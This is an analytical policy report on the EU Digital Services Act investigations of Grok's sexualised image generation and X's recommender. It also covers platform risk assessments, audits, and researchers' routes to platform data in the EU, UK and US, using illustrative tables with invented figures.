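The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok's deployment on X on January 26, 2026. It will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, including the spread of manipulated sexual images (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission will also examine whether X sent it a separate risk assessment before deploying Grok's features, as the Digital Services Act requires for features with a critical impact.

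On the same day, the Commission extended an investigation of X it had opened in December 2023. PPC Land reports that the extension covers the risks of X's recommender systems, including the effect of switching to a Grok-based one. This recommender shares the Grok name but does not make the images.

The inquiries therefore treat X's generator and its ranker separately, much as a company's separate files would. The Commission runs both inquiries and can combine the evidence, but it doesn't have to. It could find that X failed to assess either system and still never estimate their combined effect.

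Both inquiries appear to be still open in December 2026. Vergnolle treats the Grok investigation as unfinished in an article of December 3, and there appears to be no published finding on the recommender either. Other news about X and the Act concerns different matters. X is challenging a €120 million fine in court, with support from the US Justice Department, but the fine was for breaches such as misleading blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The compliance plan that the Commission accepted from X in July covers transparency and researchers' access to data (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

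### What X's risk reports left out

Vergnolle examined X's first three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The article contains no reply from X.

The third of these reports, by X (2025), describes the service around June 30, 2025, so it could not have covered the image editing at the end of that year. But Grok was already part of X, which Grok's developer, xAI, had owned since March 2025. X never names Grok in the published text, which has some redactions, but says there that it checks new features before launch if they are likely to have a critical impact. It may therefore have assessed Grok in an unpublished document, and the Commission is trying to establish whether it did, among other things.

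X treated generative AI as something that happens before content reaches the platform. It warned that new models made illegal content more likely, and that people might then spread this content on X. Elsewhere in the report, it acknowledged that content stays "eligible for amplification" by its recommender until its systems flag it. Together, the two passages describe how a generator could make a problem worse by adding items that the recommender can promote before X flags them. X did not estimate this combined effect.

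X rated the remaining risk from child sexual abuse material as low. It reached such ratings by scoring the risk without safeguards, then adjusting for the strength of its safeguards. A built-in image generator could affect both steps. One of X's safeguards compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. X also used other detection tools that might have caught new images, but a strong record against known images is limited evidence of how well X would catch new ones. X acknowledged that it had no proactive enforcement against non-consensual nudity, and it rated the remaining risk of gender-based violence as medium.

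Another weakness is that X used the number of user reports to judge how widely harmful content had spread, though it acknowledged that this measure was imperfect. Five reports about an image count the same whether 100 people saw it or 100,000 did. Someone who asked for a sexualised image is also unlikely to report it.

The scope of an audit also depends on whom it is meant to protect. Vergnolle criticises X for treating the protection of minors mostly as a question of age checks and minors' access to the platform. A child in an altered photograph may not have an account on X or ever see the image, so an audit that counted only what young users saw would miss the harm to that child.

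### Why the independent audit did not fill the gap

An independent auditor might have questioned X's choice of which systems to cover. The accounting firm BDO audited X for the period from August 24, 2024, to June 30, 2025, but reached no conclusion on whether X had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks. In *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO explains that the Commission was already investigating X under those provisions and that BDO could not get enough information about the reasons for the investigation.

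BDO's audit of X covered 75 requirements. BDO gave 51 of them a positive conclusion, sometimes with comments. Another 14 were not triggered during the period, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures for them. It did not test the remaining ten because they were under investigation, and its overall opinion was negative for that reason. Without those ten, the opinion would have been "positive with comments". X's risk assessment was among the items BDO did not test, so the negative opinion does not mean that BDO found fault with it.

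An open investigation can thus remove the most disputed subject from the audit. The audited company also has some influence over what the audit covers. X, for example, was responsible for initially determining which obligations applied to it. Auditors can still reject a company's reasoning when they examine it. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the site's case against site-wide age verification and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

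Outsiders can check which systems a risk assessment covers only if they can read it. In February, the European Ombudsman (2026) criticised the European Commission for declining to consider releasing one of X's risk assessment reports, and disagreed that the Commission could presume such reports to be confidential.

### Generative features in the 2026 reports

Most companies described AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 reports. Scott and Jahangir used a searchable library of the reports and found that in 2026 the companies discuss it in connection with many kinds of harm. Some companies had not yet published their reports, and the search matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use other terms.

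| Company | What it reported about generative AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | New risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots |
| TikTok | Illegal content is easier to make. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically |
| AliExpress | Fake reviews are harder to tell from real ones |
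| X | AI features can make synthetic intimate images cheaper to produce |

X's 2026 report goes further than its 2025 report, but Scott and Jahangir note that it mostly treats such images as a risk from content made elsewhere. The assessment therefore still largely excludes the generator, almost a year after Grok's public account posted such images on X.

The other examples also describe one component at a time. Google's new risks concern interactions between a person and a chatbot. TikTok's figure measures supply and may not cover all the synthetic videos on the platform. If TikTok also published how often it displayed the labelled videos, readers could compare their share of uploads with their share of exposures. None of the examples includes an estimate of how ranking changes exposure to generated content.

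### Whether Grok on X is a combination harm

MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that platform-wide harm often depends on how content is amplified as well as how it is created, and that building a generator into a recommender system makes the problem worse. The argument is reasonable, but it describes what could happen if X's recommender promoted Grok's images and does not measure whether the recommender did so.

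Under the threshold definition, this case is better described as a generator's harm that a platform then spread than as a combination harm. A sexualised image of a real child is illegal and harmful as soon as someone makes it, even if no feed displays it. Y10, the outcome in the generator-only condition, therefore already exceeds any reasonable limit. The case is roughly the reverse of the TikTok case, in which the European Commission objects to what a ranker does with individually acceptable videos.

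The ranker could still have made the harm much worse. If the outcome is the number of exposures, the interaction contrast could be large and positive, because the ranker can promote each new image. The ranker could also have increased the number of images, if people who saw an altered photograph in their feeds then asked Grok for one of their own.

@grok posted its results publicly, so people could find them by opening a conversation or a profile, without using the "For You" feed. An auditor who compared Grok on X with a private chatbot would therefore measure the combined effects of public posting and ranking. To separate them, the auditor would have to keep the posts public and change only the ranking.

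The remedies differ too. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December 2026, applies to the generator. If it works, it prevents the harm regardless of how the feed ranks content. A rule that kept Grok's images out of recommendations would reduce exposure, but people could still make the images and pass them on.

### Data that would show what the ranking added

X would need to link three sets of records: Grok's log of requests and images, the posts that contained those images, and every exposure to those posts. The exposure records should show whether someone saw the image in the "For You" feed, the feed of followed accounts, a conversation, a profile or a search. They should also show when X flagged the image, so an auditor could count earlier exposures.

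To estimate how many exposures the ranker caused, the auditor needs a comparison group whose feed was not ranked by engagement. Counting exposures by location would not be enough, because someone who saw an image in the "For You" feed might otherwise have seen it in the feed of followed accounts, and someone who saw it in a conversation might have opened that conversation only because the ranker had recommended the first post. If X still had a randomly chosen control group on a chronological feed in early 2026, as Twitter once did, that group's records would be the best available evidence.

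The table uses invented figures for weekly exposures to sexualised images of real people, per 1,000 users.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before Grok edited photographs on request | 10 | 20 |
| While it did so | 200 | 500 |

In this example, ranking added 300 exposures while the editing feature was available, or 60% of the total in the ranked feed. The interaction contrast is 500 − 200 − 20 + 10, or 290. The comparison between feeds is stronger evidence than the comparison over time, because X would have assigned users to feeds at random, whereas news coverage could have led people to look for the images over time. Comparing feeds before and after X's January restrictions wouldn't solve this problem, because it would mainly show the effect of limiting the generator.

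If no random group existed, X could re-rank its saved candidate pools without the engagement predictions. This would show which of Grok's images the ranker had moved up, but not how people would have behaved with a different feed. The code X has published since then would be a poor substitute for the saved records because it doesn't contain the posts or scores from those weeks.

Outside researchers would have to request such records under Article 40 of the Act, but the Commission can demand them directly. In January it ordered X to keep all documents related to Grok until the end of 2026, according to Quartz. It is unclear whether the order covers individual exposures and ranking scores. The order will expire within weeks unless the Commission has extended it.

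## What data outside auditors can obtain

To measure a harm caused by generative AI and feed ranking together, an auditor needs records from both the generator and the platform. The generator's records show which prompt and model version produced each item. The platform's records show which items the ranker chose from, how it scored them, whose feeds displayed them, and how people responded. If the company was running experiments, the auditor also needs to know which group each user was in.

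Outside auditors can obtain only some of this data. The last column of the table shows what researchers can request under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, though no one is known to have received all of it.

| Record | Test accounts | Donated data | Public pages and interfaces | Vetted access in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an item is generated | Visible labels | Visible labels | Visible labels | Also metadata and detector results |
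| Prompt and model version | The auditor's own prompts | The donor's own prompts | Only if the platform displays them | Possibly, if the platform runs the generator |
| Candidate pool | No | No | No | If the platform saved it |
| Ranking scores | No | No | No | If the platform saved them |
| Exposures | The account's own | The donor's own | Total views | Individual histories |
| Responses | The account's own | The donor's own | Total likes, shares and comments | Individual histories |
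| Experiment assignments | No | No | No | Probably |

Platforms rarely send the candidate pool, the ranking scores or the experiment assignments to a user's phone, so test accounts and data donors usually can't record them. Auditors know the prompts their own accounts typed, but most videos in a feed come from other people's prompts, which are hard to get.

The auditor also has to match the generator's records to the platform's. This is difficult when people make a video with one company's product and upload it to another company's platform, because cropping and compression can remove the metadata and make the file harder to recognise. If harmful videos are harder to match because their creators edited them more, the matched sample will understate the proportion of videos that are harmful. A saved list of links has the same bias when harmful clips disappear faster than others.

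### Public data under paragraph 12

Since 2023, paragraph 12 of Article 40 has required very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data that is already public on their services. They must do so without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Researchers usually apply directly to the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, able to keep the data secure, and studying systemic risks in the EU.

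The European Commission set out what Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires when it fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for restricting researchers' access to data. Marsh and Seiling (2026) analyse the decision in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, using the text that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published in January. For five months after paragraph 12 took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who worked on requests, all part-time, and it steered rejected applicants towards paid access. The data it offered researchers was equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

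The Commission decided that X could not charge researchers for this data, or reject them for working outside the EU or having no institutional affiliation. It also decided that X's contractual ban on scraping contradicted paragraph 12. Eligible researchers can therefore scrape public data without asking first, although a platform may block them until they show that they qualify.

On July 15, 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Executive Digest reports that X has six months to carry it out, so the deadline falls in mid-January 2027.

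Public data can help an auditor estimate how many posts on a subject carry an AI label and how many views they received in total. It doesn't show whether ten people saw a post a hundred times each or a thousand people saw it once. The decision on scraping may not protect sock puppet audits. The posts in an account's feed are usually public, but only that account sees their order, so a platform could argue that the feed is not public data. It could also object to the use of false accounts.

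### Vetted access under paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 covers data that is not public. Researchers have been able to apply for it since October 2025, under rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The procedure has six steps:

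1. The researcher consults the platform's data catalogue, which describes the data it holds. Researchers may also request data that the catalogue leaves out.
2. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the coordinator in their own institution's country or directly to the one in the platform's country. The application has to establish their affiliation, independence, funding and data security, and explain why the research needs the data. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
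3. The coordinator in the platform's country has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal "reasoned request", but can extend this. It also chooses the method of access, such as a download or a secure system in which researchers analyse the data without taking it away.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so on only two grounds, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. Either it does not have access to the data, or sharing the data would significantly weaken its security or its protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
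5. The coordinator rules on the objection within 15 days. If the platform disagrees, it can ask for mediation, which the coordinator may decline.
6. The platform provides the data, along with any codebooks, changelogs and technical documentation that researchers need to understand it.

Changelogs that list and date each change to the ranker could be especially valuable. With one, outside researchers could have properly assessed how Meta's emergency measures affected its 2020 election experiments.

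A contested request can take about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays, even if everyone meets the deadlines. That total includes 80 working days for the first decision, 30 days for the platform's objection and the coordinator's ruling, and up to 65 working days for mediation, including the time to request it and appoint a mediator. An auditor studying a fast feedback loop would therefore have to rely on records that the platform kept from the start.

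### How many researchers have obtained access

The coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, some concerning AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) cites a Commission official who said nobody had yet obtained access but the process was improving. The coordinators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

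By then, the standard 80 working days had passed for every application in the May count, so the coordinators must have refused each application, extended or missed its deadline, or considered its paperwork incomplete. There appears to be no published total of refusals.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a refused team's account of its application for TikTok data. The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the website opened, and the Irish coordinator rejected the application on February 19. Two members had taken part in an earlier pilot of the procedure, but the application failed on five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests or proved that it could keep the data secure.

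If the coordinators had approved no requests by September, platforms had none to object to, so these delays are not evidence that platforms are resisting vetted requests. The Commission can fine a platform that withholds data from vetted researchers, but that does not help researchers whose applications never reach the platform.

Requests for public data have had mixed results. Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of the applications in a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Researchers report their own results to the tracker, so the figures may not be representative. It is also unclear how a researcher can challenge an unfair rejection. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the case law has not settled whether individuals can take very large platforms to court for breaching the Act.

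### Whether prompts and generation logs count as data

Neither the Digital Services Act nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms can exploit this gap to limit what researchers receive. A floating signifier is a term without a fixed meaning that competing groups try to define to suit their own interests. Annabell examined the regulations, the data catalogues that platforms began publishing in November 2025, and ten submissions to a consultation on the delegated act. The submissions covered 15 of the 25 very large platforms and search engines.

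Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, whereas X objected to sharing raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building software to log something they don't already record. Of the companies' data catalogues, Zalando's covers the most, including A/B tests (experiments that compare versions of a product) and content moderation, while Meta and Google mostly link to existing datasets and interfaces. Annabell worries that platforms' preference for numbers in predefined tables could exclude qualitative research. An auditor might need the wording of a prompt or an internal discussion of a ranking change, neither of which fits easily into such a table.

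The delegated act doesn't mention prompts, but it supports a broad reading of what data researchers can request. Its examples include individual histories of exposure and engagement, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. These are "current examples", and the list is expected to change. A prompt typed into a platform's own generator resembles the interaction data already on the list. If an auditor needs it to study a systemic risk, there is a good case that they can request it.

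Auditors have a weaker case for obtaining data from a generator outside the platform. TikTok cannot supply the prompt for a video made with another company's product, and Article 40 does not apply to that company unless the Commission has designated its service. A platform may also have deleted its own generation logs and could then object that it no longer has the data.

The same objection could block access to the candidate pool and the ranking scores, because a platform might discard them as soon as it has built a feed. Saving a sample would not be expensive. If a platform logged 10,000 randomly chosen users for four weeks, with 20 feed requests per user per day, 500 candidates per request and 15 predictions per candidate, it would store 42 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they would take up 168 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. But the delegated act allows for the possibility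 that data does not exist, so researchers probably can't use it to make a platform start logging.

### What ChatGPT's designation opens to researchers

In August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Article 40 will then apply to a product that mainly generates content. Weller called the search engine label odd, but explained that ChatGPT now includes search and that the Act has no separate category for very large AI services.

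Paragraph 12 will probably yield little, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private. Paragraph 4 is more promising. A researcher could request records showing which web pages ChatGPT retrieved for a sample of health questions, which of them it used, which model version wrote the answers, and whether the user's stored memories influenced them. With those records, an auditor could separate the effect of the choice of pages from the effect of how the answer was written far more reliably than by pasting pages into a new session.

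It is less clear whether researchers could request conversations that involve no search or images that people generate in ChatGPT and post elsewhere. OpenAI could argue that these have nothing to do with a search engine. A researcher could reply that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a whole and that the law covers risks from a service's related systems.

To follow such images into a feed, researchers would have to apply separately to OpenAI and the platform for data. The companies might not have to match their files to each other's, especially if regulators accept Meta's argument about creating new data.

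### The platforms' case for limiting access

Privacy is the platforms' best argument against sharing data with outside auditors, particularly prompts and chats. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and relationships, often in enough detail to identify them even without their names. Exposure histories are sensitive too, because a feed full of videos about depression may reflect the viewer's own condition.

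Privacy law does not prevent platforms from sharing this data. The delegated act treats sharing personal data with vetted researchers as a legal obligation, which gives platforms a lawful basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Researchers need their own lawful basis and must plan for the risks. Keeping the data in a secure system could remove much of that risk. To estimate an interaction contrast, for example, an auditor could run a classifier on the prompts inside the system and export only the averages and standard errors for each condition.

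According to Bruns, platforms also argued that researchers might handle data negligently. Weller objected that the same companies regularly sell data to paying customers. This objection is strong for public posts, which X was selling in much the same form as it offered to researchers. It is weaker for private chats and exposure histories, unless a platform sells those too.

Some records raise reasonable security concerns. If scammers learned the score at which a platform's detector flags an ad as generated, they could keep adjusting an ad until it passed. Researchers can often avoid this risk by studying old versions of a detector, or by receiving its decisions without the scores.

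Platforms also want to protect trade secrets and keep competitors from using their content. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) links recent access restrictions partly to companies' efforts to stop rival AI developers from training on their data without permission. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions for access but not an automatic refusal. X has published its ranking code, which makes it harder to argue that every detail of a ranker must stay secret, though the code contains no user data.

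The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted on September 17, 2026, have no section on researchers' access to data, but their recommendations on recommender systems affect audits. While a user has chosen a feed that isn't based on profiling, the platform should stop collecting and processing personal data for profiling. This would make such feeds a cleaner baseline, but it could also leave the platform with fewer records of how those users responded. An auditor might then be able to compare what users saw in the two kinds of feed, but not how they engaged with it.

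According to the guidelines, recommending specific content may also count as an automated "decision" about a person under the GDPR, particularly when it can have serious consequences. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. If courts apply this to feeds, people who donate data could ask a platform why it recommended particular videos, in addition to requesting a list of what they watched.

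### Access in the United Kingdom and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the UK government powers to create a system for researchers to access data for online safety research, but the UK has not yet set one up. On September 9, 2026, a taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, concluded that researchers still faced significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

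*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes three routes to data that the taskforce wants to develop together. The first is scraping for public-interest research. Regulators would start by clarifying the rules, and a later law could protect researchers who scrape. The second is data donation, which would become more standardised and eventually continuous. The third is an independent body with legal powers to obtain data from platforms and pass it to researchers. Only this body could supply candidate pools, ranking scores or experiment assignments, but it will take the longest to build because its funding, governance and technical design are still undecided.

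The US has no equivalent of Article 40. Senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on researcher access, but it has not become law. Researchers have also lost two of their main sources of data. X ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

| | EU | UK | US |
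|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | Legal right for eligible researchers | No working system | No general legal right |
| Non-public data | Legal right after vetting, with no approvals by mid-September 2026 | Powers to create a system | Bill before the Senate |
| Terms that ban scraping | Not valid against eligible researchers, according to the Commission | Taskforce wants clearer guidance and later a legal protection | Companies can try to enforce them in court |

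The threat of a lawsuit can deter researchers even if the company would lose. Marsh and Seiling describe X as a leader in suing researchers over data access, and say that Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, in 2021. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, so their article is partly one party's account. Researchers also worry that accepting a platform's terms to use its official interface could increase their legal risk if they scrape the site as well.

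British and American researchers can use the EU's rules if they study risks in the EU, because neither route requires them to live there. The Commission's decision on X also allows for data from outside the EU when it strengthens such a study. But getting access under EU law would not necessarily protect an American researcher from a lawsuit in the US.

### What TikTok's internal test could reveal

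Companies' own experiments may contain the best evidence on combined systems, because only companies can change a feed for millions of randomly chosen people. TikTok, for example, had a control group that did not receive its protections against repetitive content. The public learned about it from journalists. Bell (2026), in *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*, reports that US senators questioned the company about the test in August, and that a teenager who died by suicide was reportedly part of it. One death cannot show whether the missing protections made a difference, but comparing self-harm content, distress reports or time spent in the two groups could provide much better evidence.

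A control group kept for several years could also show whether generated content makes the protection more important. TikTok's protection dates from 2021, before AI video generators were widely available. Suppose TikTok had kept a small control group and counted how many users per thousand saw at least 50 videos about sadness in a day. The figures are invented.

| | With protection | Without protection |
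|---|---|---|
| 2021, few generated videos | 4 | 7 |
| 2026, many generated videos | 5 | 12 |

The protection prevents 3 cases per thousand in 2021 and 7 in 2026, so the interaction contrast is (12 − 5) − (7 − 4), or 4. Random assignment supports both estimates of the protection's effect, but it doesn't establish why the effect grew. TikTok's users, ranker and protection may all have changed in five years. Generated videos would be a more likely explanation if the effect grew mainly for subjects on which they became common.

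A vetted researcher could try to request such records, although the delegated act's example of A/B tests refers to features that a platform has not yet released, and TikTok withheld a protection that other users already had. The act's examples are not exhaustive, and paragraph 4 expressly covers research into whether a platform's safety measures work. It is less clear whether data on American users would help researchers understand risks in the EU. Researchers could argue that TikTok uses similar protections in Europe, and also request records of any European control groups.
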